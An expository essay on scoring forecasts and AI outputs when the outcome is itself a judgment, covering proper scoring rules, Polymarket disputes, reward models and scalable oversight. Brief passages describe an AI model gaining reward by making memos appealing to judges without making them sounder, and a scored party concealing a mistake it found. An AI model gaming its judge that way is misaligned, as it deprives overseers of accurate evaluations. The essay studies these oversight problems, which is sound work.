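# Scoring forecasts and judgments when the outcome is itself a matter of judgment

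## How scoring works, and how an outcome comes to be contested

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. The first ones came from meteorology around 1950. Economists now use them to find out what people believe, and engineers use them to train AI models. Somebody always has to supply the outcome, which is easy for rain but harder when the question is whether a peace deal counts as permanent or an essay is sound. Reasonable people dispute such calls, and the forecaster's grade depends on how the dispute is settled. Developers face the same difficulty when they train an AI model on human verdicts about its work, because those verdicts serve as the outcome.

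### Proper scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number r between 0 and 1, the probability that the forecaster reports for yes. The outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is (r − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is log r after a yes and log(1 − r) after a no. Higher is better, and the same forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Both signs are in use in the literature, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They put a minus sign before the logarithm, so lower is better for both scores.

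Brier's aim in 1950 was a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and reports r. The Brier score that this forecaster expects is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q

= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q) because it does not contain r. The other term is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so only reporting one's belief gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. For the log score, the expected value is q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), and setting its derivative to zero again gives r = q.

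Some sensible-looking scoring formulas reward exaggeration. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. If the squared gap between the report r and the outcome y is replaced with the plain gap, the expected penalty becomes 0.6 − 0.2r. That is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1. A rule is proper if no report beats the honest one in expectation, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero-one loss as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 has the same expected penalty for reporting 0.95 as for reporting 0.6.

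Proper scoring rules have two limits even when nobody disputes the outcome. First, honest reporting is the best strategy only for forecasters who want the highest expected score. Those who are averse to risk, or who care only about finishing first, may do better by reporting a probability they don't believe. Second, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. If nineteen of twenty events happen, a forecaster who said 0.999 each time has an average Brier score of 0.050 and beats one who said 0.85 each time, who scores 0.058. The log score reverses the order, −0.35 against −0.25, because it penalizes the single confident miss far more heavily. Choosing a contest's scoring rule is therefore already a judgment. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and its competitor Metaculus uses the log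 score.

The proof of properness also assumes that the scorer records the same thing the forecaster has a belief about. This is easy to miss because the letter y stands for both. With rain, the two are the same. But suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a deal amounts to permanent peace, and thinks there is only a 60% chance that the person in charge will declare it so. If the scorer records the declaration, the forecaster's best report is 0.6, which has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for a report of 0.9. The algebra still holds, but the rule now rewards honesty about the declaration. A strictly proper rule elicits a true belief about whatever is recorded, so whether it elicits the belief anyone wanted depends on how the record is made.

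### Four ways in which an outcome becomes contested

On forecasting platforms, resolution means declaring how a question came out. The judge is whoever decides a contested outcome, whether a person, a panel, a vote or an AI model, and the judge's yes-or-no decision is a ruling. Judges are needed for at least four reasons, and a remedy that suits one can be useless for another.

A question may contain a vague term. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports on a prediction market where traders knew that an interim agreement existed but disputed whether it met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. Better drafting can prevent much of this disagreement. Metaculus tells its question writers to keep to well-defined facts, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of what to avoid. It suggests asking instead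 for the country's future score in a named report on freedom. That question is clearer, but it is a different question, and the report's score is itself somebody's assessment.

An outcome can be contested because evidence is missing or conflicting, even when the question is clearly worded and something definite happened. The forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question that is to be resolved by a particular media outlet's reporting, but the outlet then closes. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a police officer reconstructing a crime. Nobody doubts that there was a culprit, but the officer has only eyewitness accounts, which may not agree.

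Some questions ask for a judgment of quality or value. A journal editor, for example, asks reviewers whether a paper deserves publication. Reviewers with the full text can still disagree, either because they weigh originality against rigour differently or because one of them missed a mistake. These disagreements look alike to an outsider, but somebody could correct a missed mistake, whereas a difference in weighting may not be an error at all.

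Finally, a question may concern a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a choice nobody made, which no one can observe. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows why conditional markets do not solve this problem. One could run two markets on the death rate, one conditional on a health measure being adopted and the other on its not being adopted, and cancel the market whose condition is not met. But governments may adopt the measure only when deaths are already high. The market conditional on adoption would then predict more deaths, even if the measure saves lives.

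Real outcomes are often contested for several of these reasons at once. People may disagree about whether a social media post is misinformation, another example from Srinivasan and colleagues, because the term is vague, the evidence is thin and their values differ. Some questions look similar but do not belong in this category. Lehmann mentions an expert who forecasts a firm's bankruptcy and knows that a bankrupt firm will not pay for the forecast. Everyone will agree on whether the firm failed, and the only problem is the payment.

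In Lehmann's view, the problem extends well beyond badly written questions, because when someone wants another person's honest belief, the truth usually does not emerge soon enough to check it. Forecasting tournaments look orderly partly because their organisers select questions that can be checked in time.

### A reward model as a forecaster of a judge

Developers of AI systems cannot choose their tasks so freely, since people want advice and help with essays as well as with arithmetic. They usually train a reward model on human or AI judgments to predict which output a judge would prefer, then use its predictions to train another model.

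The modern version goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One of their goals was to get a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a function that assigned a number, the reward, to what happened in the clips, and interpreted that function as a predictor of the person's choice.

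The step from rewards to predictions uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the chance that a judge prefers one item to another. If answer a has reward R(a) and answer b has reward R(b), then

P(judge prefers a to b) = exp R(a) / (exp R(a) + exp R(b)) = σ(R(a) − R(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so a high reward means that the judge would probably choose this answer over others, and carries no verdict on whether the answer is good enough.

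To train the model, developers take each recorded comparison and minimise

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability the model had given to the judge's choice, so its logarithm is the log score. The minus sign only turns a score to maximise into a loss to minimise. If the model's reward for answer a is 1 higher than for answer b, its loss is 0.31 when the judge picks a and 1.31 when the judge picks b. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this loss as the standard recipe, with labels from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

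A reward model is thus a forecaster of judges' preferences, scored by a strictly proper rule. Since the expected log score is highest when the predicted probabilities match those of the recorded outcomes, the best fit reproduces the judges' behaviour. If seven judges in ten prefer *a* to *b*, training pushes the gap in reward towards log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, where the predicted probability is 0.7. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training as moving the model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data. No term in the training objective measures whether *a* is actually better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the learned reward approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes.

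Christiano and colleagues had to decide how to handle unclear verdicts, and their choices resemble those of people who run forecasting questions. They counted a comparison as half a win for each clip if the person called the two equally good, and discarded it if the person could not compare them. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × σ(R(a) − R(b)) + 0.05. The prediction then never rises above 0.95, however large the gap in reward. They made this allowance because people still make some mistakes when one clip is far better, which presupposes that the comparison has a correct answer.

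### Why oversight of strong systems lives with contested judgments

Christiano's raters could see whether the robot had landed on its feet. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder case of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight, a term that also covers methods for such supervision. An older use, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper, concerned how to get the most out of limited human attention. The field is now defined by overseers who lack the skill to judge a case, and who therefore could not settle it by looking longer, as an overseer who was only short of time could in principle do.

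Since such systems did not yet exist in 2022, Bowman and colleagues studied the problem with an experimental design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. For a first trial, the team simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, some from specialist exams and some about a long story that participants had five minutes to read. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. The team excluded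 a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the model and so did not qualify as a non-expert.

Those percentages could be calculated because someone already knew the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues say the research aims to develop methods reliable enough to use without experts, on tasks where the AI system is better than any available expert. They note that overseers would then have no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions is correct. The only record of whether an answer was good would be the overseers' own conclusion. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that this follows from the definition, since a task needs scalable oversight precisely because people struggle to evaluate it. It adds that when a system trained this way appears to be misbehaving, the overseer cannot easily tell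 whether the system has gone wrong or is responding correctly to something the overseer missed.

Contested judgments are the norm in scalable oversight but only occasional in forecasting tournaments. Oversight has some exceptions, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. In other cases, adding more judges may not help, because people may tend to make errors in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the open research problems how to keep oversight reliable when human errors are systematic in this way.

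### The memo example

A small example makes the rival proposals easier to compare. An AI model writes a policy memo, and seven of ten reviewers judge it sound. Before the reviews came in, forecaster A had given a probability of 0.9 that the memo was sound, and forecaster B had given 0.7. Either forecaster could be a person or a model trained to predict approval. The Brier score requires a single value of y, but the reviewers have supplied seven yeses and three noes.

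Some of the proposals also require knowing how often reviewers err. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, describe this with two error rates. Both rates assume a hidden fact, meaning a true answer that nobody observes directly. The first, e0, is the chance that a reviewer says yes when the hidden fact is no, and the second, e1, is the chance that a reviewer says no when it is yes. For the memo, let e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.3. A reviewer then wrongly approves an unsound memo one time in five and wrongly rejects a sound one three times in ten.

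Liu and Chen show that a judgment carries information about the hidden fact unless the two error rates add up to 1, in which case a yes is equally likely whether or not the fact is true. Here they add up to 0.5, so the reviewers' judgments are informative even though they make mistakes. The number 0.7 now has three different meanings: the share of these ten reviewers who approved, B's probability that the memo is sound, and the chance that a reviewer approves a sound memo.

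### Six positions and three questions

Writers on forecasting, statistics, economics and machine learning have proposed at least six ways to score A and B.

- Name a judge in advance and score every forecast against that judge's ruling, right or wrong.
- Settle the question at a probability, a number between 0 and 1, when neither yes nor no does justice to what happened.
- Treat each review as a noisy reading of a hidden fact, and use e0 and e1 to correct the score for the reviewers' mistakes.
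- Do without an outcome, and score people by how their reports relate to other people's reports, which economists call peer prediction.
- Take the whole spread of judgments as the outcome, and ask forecasters to predict how opinion will divide.
- Score only those parts of the question that somebody can check, and leave the remainder unscored.

Much of the disagreement among them is about three questions. One is whether a hidden fact exists. The error rates for the memo are meaningful only if "sound" has a true answer that a reviewer can get wrong. If it has none, the three dissenters made no mistake, and correcting for them removes an opinion.

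It also matters whether judges err independently. Ten reviewers are much better evidence than one if each goes wrong for different reasons, but they may be little better than one if they all learned from the same textbook or are copies of one AI model.

It also matters whether the party being scored can influence the judge. A weather forecaster has no control over whether it rains, but the author of a memo can tailor it to its reviewers. An AI model being trained against a reward model earns more reward for making its memos more appealing to the judge, whether or not they become sounder.

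## Name a judge and score against the ruling

The simplest way to get a single outcome from the memo's ten reviews is to announce who will decide, and by what procedure, before anyone forecasts, and then score forecasters A and B against the ruling. Football bettors accept this arrangement, since bookmakers pay out on the score the referee allowed, even if it includes a goal that should not have stood.

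### The case for a named judge

Forecasters can take into account a judge they know about. In the earlier peace-deal example, the forecaster reports 0.6 despite being 90% sure of the peace. A supporter of named judges would say the forecaster is doing the job properly, though the report looks like a failure if the aim was to learn about the deal. On this view, the judge's habits are one more fact about the world, which a forecaster can study from past rulings or by asking how the judge would treat an awkward case.

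Scoring also stays as simple as it was for rain. The organiser does not have to estimate anybody's error rate, and the rule remains strictly proper for the ruling. Nobody has to settle whether "sound" has a true answer, because people who disagree about that can still agree on what the panel decided.

If the questions are well written, the judge is rarely needed. Traders on Polymarket, the prediction market that hosted the Iran question, formally challenge about one outcome in 320, according to *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026).

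If the reviewers are to decide, the organiser must also say how to combine their ten reviews into one ruling. For the memo, that choice determines who wins.

| Procedure announced in advance | Ruling | Brier score of A (0.9) | Brier score of B (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of the ten | yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| At least eight of the ten | no | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| One of the ten, drawn by lot | yes in seven draws out of ten | 0.25 on average | 0.21 on average |

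A wins comfortably under a majority vote. B wins under the stricter threshold and does slightly better on average if a single reviewer decides. Each procedure is fair to forecasters who know about it beforehand, since they can adjust their forecasts. But an organiser who chose the procedure after reading the reviews would also be choosing the winner.

### What the forecaster is then forecasting

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to the memo being sound, and a single reviewer will rule. A yes can come about in two ways. The memo may be sound and the reviewer may recognise it, which has probability p(1 − e1), or the memo may be unsound and the reviewer may approve it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)e0. The honest forecast of the ruling is the sum:

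report = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0.

With the memo's error rates, e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.3, this becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. Forecasters should therefore report between 0.2, if they are certain that the memo is unsound, and 0.7, if they are certain that it is sound.

A reader who knows the error rates can recover p from a report, since p = (report − 0.2)/0.5. B's 0.7 gives p = 1, or complete certainty. A's 0.9 would require p = 1.4, which is impossible, so A either forgot that reviewers make mistakes or thinks they make fewer than these rates imply.

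The numbers change again when a panel decides. If the ten reviewers err independently, a sound memo gets at least six approvals about 85% of the time, and an unsound one less than 1% of the time. Someone certain that the memo is sound should therefore report 0.85 if a majority of the ten decides, but 0.7 if one reviewer does. A policymaker who sees only the number cannot tell how much of it reflects the forecaster's belief about the memo and how much reflects the reviewers' expected errors.

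A fallible judge also makes skill harder to detect. Suppose half of all memos are sound, and one forecaster knows exactly which ones while another knows only the proportion. Scored on whether each memo is actually sound, their average Brier scores would be 0 and 0.25. Scored against a single reviewer's rulings, they would be 0.185 and 0.2475, even if both forecasters allow perfectly for the reviewer's mistakes. The better forecaster's advantage shrinks to a quarter of what it was, so the organiser needs many more questions to detect it.

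The formula's least realistic feature is probably that it uses the same e0 for every memo. A fluent memo with a buried mistake might persuade nine reviewers in ten, which makes e0 0.9 for that memo. A forecaster who has found the mistake knows that p is 0 but should still report 0.9. That forecast predicts the ruling very well but gives the reader no information about the mistake. People overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do would most want to hear about mistakes like this.

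### Detailed rules or general principles

Forecasters can allow for a judge only if they can roughly predict the judge's rulings, which is why so much effort goes into wording questions. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim compares the ways of writing resolution rules to accounting standards. American standards rely mostly on detailed rules meant to cover every case. International standards rely more on principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances, and leave more to the accountant. People still have to trust either whoever drafts the detailed rules or whoever applies the principles.

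In Manheim's account, forecasters usually want rules, while the people who read the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. A rule can end up answering a very different question. For example, a question meant to forecast how many people caught COVID-19 in the first half of 2020 could end up forecasting how quickly countries rolled out tests. Something similar happened in the original Good Judgment tournament. The organisers wanted to know whether China would become more aggressive in the South China Sea, and wrote a rule that required a deadly clash between countries. The question was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

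Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, ran a market on whether the government would forgive student debt. Under the market's rules, only a law or an executive order counted, so when the government announced debt relief by another route, traders who had correctly expected relief lost money.

Manheim would keep the rules but have question writers record each question's purpose and name the final decision-maker beforehand. For example, whether a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, will pass the Senate with 51 votes is easy to settle, but the answer is "no" if another bill absorbs the same measures and passes instead. He prefers to ask whether Congress will enact a bill *such as* H.R. 2280 that limits or bans straw purchases, where one person buys a gun for another. He concedes that this version is harder to resolve and more open to dispute.

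A reader commented on the post that the harm from uncertainty about the resolution probably outweighs the benefit of matching the question's purpose more closely. The reader had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after what they saw as a change to the criteria of a market on the US election. Manheim replied with a narrower claim, that a question's purpose should decide between readings only when the wording is ambiguous. The reader objected that wording can be clear to some people and unclear to others.

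That objection seems right to me as a matter of how disputes arise, one might say, but it does not favour detailed rules either.

 The student debt rules were perfectly clear, and they still surprised the people who had traded on the headline.

### How Polymarket settles a disputed question

Polymarket combines the two approaches. Each market has written rules, and if traders disagree about how to apply them, token holders on UMA, a separate crypto platform, act as the judge by voting. Polymarket's documentation describes the steps.

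1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses the bond. One who is right gets it back with a reward.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the market pays out.
3. A challenge opens a second round with a new proposal, which also stands if nobody challenges it.
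4. A second challenge starts a debate of 24 to 48 hours, during which people post evidence in UMA's chat channels.
5. Holders of the UMA token then vote, which takes about two more days.

In rare cases, Polymarket also clarifies a market's rules after trading has begun.

Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. Ynetnews reports in *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* that voters on the winning side also receive some of the tokens that the losing side had committed. UMA intends this to reward truthful voting, which it does if voters expect the truth to win. But a voter who reads the contract one way and expects most tokens to go the other way earns more by joining the majority. Each voter is therefore partly a forecaster as well as a judge, and nothing stops voters from holding bets on the outcome.

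### A suit and a peace deal

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that trading exceeded $200 million. Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said that it lacked a tie or that the pieces did not match. More evidence would not have settled the disagreement, since everybody could look at the photographs. People proposed and challenged both outcomes, and UMA's token holders voted no. Losing traders complained that a few people controlled the vote, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

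In the messier Iran dispute of June 2026, traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by various dates. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that trading across those dates had exceeded $345 million by June 15. The two governments had announced an agreement over the preceding weekend. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a deal had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them.

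Both sides could quote the text, which declared an "immediate and permanent end" to military operations but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The June 15 contract also had a timing problem. It required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments, and critics said the formal signing came only on June 17. That day, President Trump called the document a memorandum of understanding and said the United States could resume bombing if he disliked it.

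The token holders ruled yes. The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power was on that side while the vote was still open. The market then paid out as if the two countries had signed a permanent agreement by June 15. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* gives the final trading volume as $478.91 million across all dates, including $177.37 million on the June 15 contract.

Critics of the ruling point out that a few people held much of the voting power. Before the result, Dina reported that nine token holders controlled half of it. One of the losing traders later calculated that seven of the 565 voters had cast 50.3% of the votes, all for yes. But if the 99% figure held until the end, nearly all the other votes were also for yes, so the seven did not overrule the others. Near-unanimity is still weaker evidence than it looks, because voters are rewarded for being in the majority and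 so have a reason to follow the side that seems likely to win.

CTech also spoke to a trader who lost 100,000 shekels after reasoning that the two countries could not make permanent peace before they had dealt with Iran's nuclear programme. The trader may well have been right about the peace, since the two sides were attacking each other again within weeks. But the vote determined the payout, and the trader's reasoning was a poor forecast of the vote.

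Other disputes are about what evidence the judge may consider. Earlier that June, token holders had ruled that the company Strategy sold no bitcoin before May 31. Objectors said that it had sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterward. Two judges may also rule differently on the same event. Polymarket ruled that Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

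### How much careful wording can do

Cases like these attract attention because they are unusual. Of the 529,408 resolved Polymarket markets for which Mahrous and Di Pietro could see a dispute history, traders had challenged 1,634, or 0.31%. But the challenged markets were large, accounting for 8.6% of the trading volume in that group and 5.8% of the volume in the full sample of 802,863 markets. One likely reason is that a $750 bond matters little to a trader with a large position. Some challenges may also concern proposals that came too early, so the count may include more than disagreements about meaning.

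How often traders challenge an outcome depends heavily on where it comes from.

| Source that settles the market | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's own description only | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

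The last figure is based on only 18 disputes. After adjusting for topic and date, Mahrous and Di Pietro still found that the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets without an identifiable source as for markets with a mechanical feed.

To study the drafting of the rules, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 34%. Markets with at least one clause about a special case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those markets, fuller coverage of special cases was associated with lower odds. They suggest that writers add these clauses when they already expect trouble. They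 present these findings as associations and don't claim that simpler wording would have prevented the disputes.

Wen and colleagues are more sceptical that wording causes disputes. They gave four AI models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, with twelve worked examples, and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concluded that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports. Mahrous and Di Pietro did better with a statistical model that also used the type of source and the topic. It ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. Yet even among the 5% of markets it rated riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

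These results are compatible if drafting changes the odds of a dispute and events determine whether a particular question is disputed. They support the claim that careful wording prevents disputes, but only up to a point, because writers do not assign sources to questions at random. A price feed can settle a market on the price of bitcoin but not one on permanent peace. Part of the gap between 0.08% and 1.01% therefore reflects the subject of the questions, and redrafting could not remove that part without changing what is being asked.

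### AI models as judges

A token vote takes days, and its result depends on who holds the tokens. An AI model could rule in minutes. If the organiser named a fixed version in advance, forecasters could try hypothetical cases on it, which would make its rulings unusually easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 settled Polymarket disputes. They told each model to apply the platform's rules and to search only for information from before UMA's decision. They ran every case three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.58%, and the lowest-scoring model agreed in 71.43%.

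The study uses UMA's ruling as the correct answer, so these percentages measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. A model that said Zelensky wore a suit would be marked wrong even if he did wear one. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA 27 times, and nobody knows in how many of those cases it had the better reading. The figures also need a baseline. Wen and colleagues say that even the weakest model beat chance by a wide margin, which is true if chance means a coin toss. But if UMA had ruled no in seven disputes out of ten, a model that always answered no would have scored 70%, and they do not report how the rulings were split. For a trader who wants to predict the vote, though, agreement with UMA is the right measure.

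*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Its system wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolved them. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome, and a fourth agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in on the 131 questions where the three disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

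The expert found four errors: two wrong yes-or-no rulings and two questions that the system should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, or about 95% accuracy, their headline figure. The estimate is slightly above 4% because they assumed at the start that every error rate was equally likely, which gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 2). Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 9.8%.

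That accuracy was measured on questions that the team had selected for clarity. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine, after AI models had checked them for ambiguity and for whether an agent could resolve them. UMA's docket consists of unclear questions that traders thought worth disputing, so comparing the 95% with the 89.58% is a poor way to tell which judge is better.

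Even a small rate of wrong rulings matters when forecasters' scores are close. If a forecaster puts 0.9 on the correct side of every question, each wrong ruling raises that question's Brier score from 0.01 to 0.81. Two wrong rulings in a hundred would add 0.016 to the average. That is about the gap between the two best models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.134 and GPT-5 at 0.149. The same wrong rulings apply to both models, so most of the added error cancels in the comparison, but they penalize the more confident model more.

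### Majority labels and written rubrics

Developers who train reward models also have to choose a judge. They often show each pair of answers to several people and record the majority's choice. This removes many careless mistakes, but it also means the reward reflects the majority's preference instead of one person's.

Suppose that seven in ten people in the pool of raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b*. If the developers record one rater's choice per comparison, training pushes the gap in reward towards 0.85, as described earlier. If they instead record the majority choice of three independent raters, that choice is *a* 78% of the time, and the gap moves towards 1.29. With nine raters, it is *a* 90% of the time, and the gap moves towards 2.21. A larger panel makes the same moderate preference look like a strong one, because the recorded label leaves out the dissent. Similarly, a single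 label of "sound" for the memo doesn't show that three reviewers rejected it.

Scoring with a rubric resembles Manheim's detailed rules. Developers write a list of criteria with points attached, a model judge marks each output against it, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric for policy memos might give points for stating the policy's cost, naming a source for every figure and comparing at least one alternative. Such criteria make the judge more predictable and let the developers see why a memo lost points. But a memo can meet every criterion and still rest on a false assumption that the rubric does not mention, much as the student debt market did not cover the route the government took. The developers could add the criterion "the argument is sound", but the model judge would then be deciding the original question again.

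The Polymarket experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some idea of how consistently models apply written rules. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the disputes, while GPT-4o did so on only 64%. A version of GPT-4o with search was more consistent than the ordinary version, at 86%, but agreed with the human judge, UMA, less often, in 71% of cases compared with 78%.

Bosse and colleagues compared model judges with human experts on question quality, which is itself a matter of judgment. Two model judges, one checking for ambiguity and the other assessing overall quality, had given every question in the final set the top mark, "great". Outside forecasters examined 149 of these questions and objected to about a quarter, rejecting 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and setting aside 25 more as trivial or uninteresting.

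## Settle the question at a probability

A judge who must rule yes or no on the memo has to disregard either seven approvals or three rejections. Under probabilistic resolution, the judge instead settles the question at a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.7. In 1654, Pascal and Fermat solved a similar problem for gamblers who abandon a game halfway. They gave each player a share of the stakes equal to that player's chance of winning from that point.

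Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly in play money, lets a question's author resolve it to a percentage. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Daniel Reeves argues that authors should usually try this before annulment, which cancels the question so that nobody gets a score. Annulment takes back profits even from traders who predicted a price movement and had already sold, and traders who expect it will put less work into their estimates. Authors can also use it to cheat. Reeves imagines someone who asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on yes. When none arrive, the author starts a debate about whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials, then avoids losing the bet by cancelling the question in the name of fairness. Reeves would rather have an author decide that a messy outcome "counts as 75% YES" and pay out accordingly.

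Settling a question at a probability also makes scores depend less on luck. Suppose one more piece of evidence moves a judge's probability from 0.45 to 0.55. If the judge has to rule yes or no, forecaster A's Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.01. If the judge can settle at a probability, the score falls only from 0.45 to 0.37.

### The settlement formula

Let p be the forecast and q the number at which the judge settles. S(p,1) is the score that the forecast would earn after a yes, and S(p,0) the score after a no. The settlement score mixes the two in proportion to q:

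S(p,q) = qS(p,1) + (1 − q)S(p,0).

For the Brier score, this works out to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster does not know q in advance, but has some expectation of it, m. Because the formula is a straight line in q, the expected score depends on q only through that average:

expected score = mS(p,1) + (1 − m)S(p,0).

This is also the expected score of somebody who believes that an ordinary yes-or-no event has probability m. Under a strictly proper rule, that person does best by reporting m, so the best report here is the forecaster's expectation of q. The proof works for both the Brier score and the log score. It would fail if the score were the absolute difference between p and q, because the forecaster would then do best by reporting the median of q instead of its average.

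If the judge settles the memo question at 0.7, A's forecast of 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. B's forecast of 0.7 does better, scoring 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the judge had ruled yes, A would have done better, with 0.01 to B's 0.09. The log score at 0.7 also favours B, with −0.61 to A's −0.76.

These Brier scores are the averages that A and B would get if one randomly chosen reviewer decided the question. Random selection makes B's small advantage hard to see, however, because A wins by 0.08 in seven draws out of ten and loses by 0.32 in the other three. An organiser using it would need 84 such memos before B's expected lead of 0.04 was twice its standard error, whereas settling at 0.7 shows the lead on the first memo.

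B's forecast matched the settlement probability q exactly but still scored 0.21. That penalty comes from the term q(1 − q), which is zero for a clear outcome and reaches 0.25 for an even split. It makes forecasters who answer contested questions look worse than those who answer clear ones. An organiser can subtract this term, which leaves A with 0.04 and B with 0. Subtracting it doesn't change any forecaster's best report, because no forecaster controls q.

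The formula cannot distinguish between two different expectations. A forecaster who is sure that the reviewers will split seven to three in favor should report 0.7, and so should one who thinks there is a 70% chance that all ten will approve and a 30% chance that all ten will reject. Telling them apart requires a forecast of the whole split, which is a separate proposal.

### Three meanings of the number

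The proof works wherever q comes from, but the choice of q can decide who wins. People who propose settling at 0.7 could mean any of these:

- **A judge's credence.** The memo either is or isn't sound, and the judge is 70% sure that it is.
- **A share of judges.** Seven reviewers in ten said yes.
- **A degree of truth.** "Sound" is vague, and the memo is sound to the extent of 0.7.

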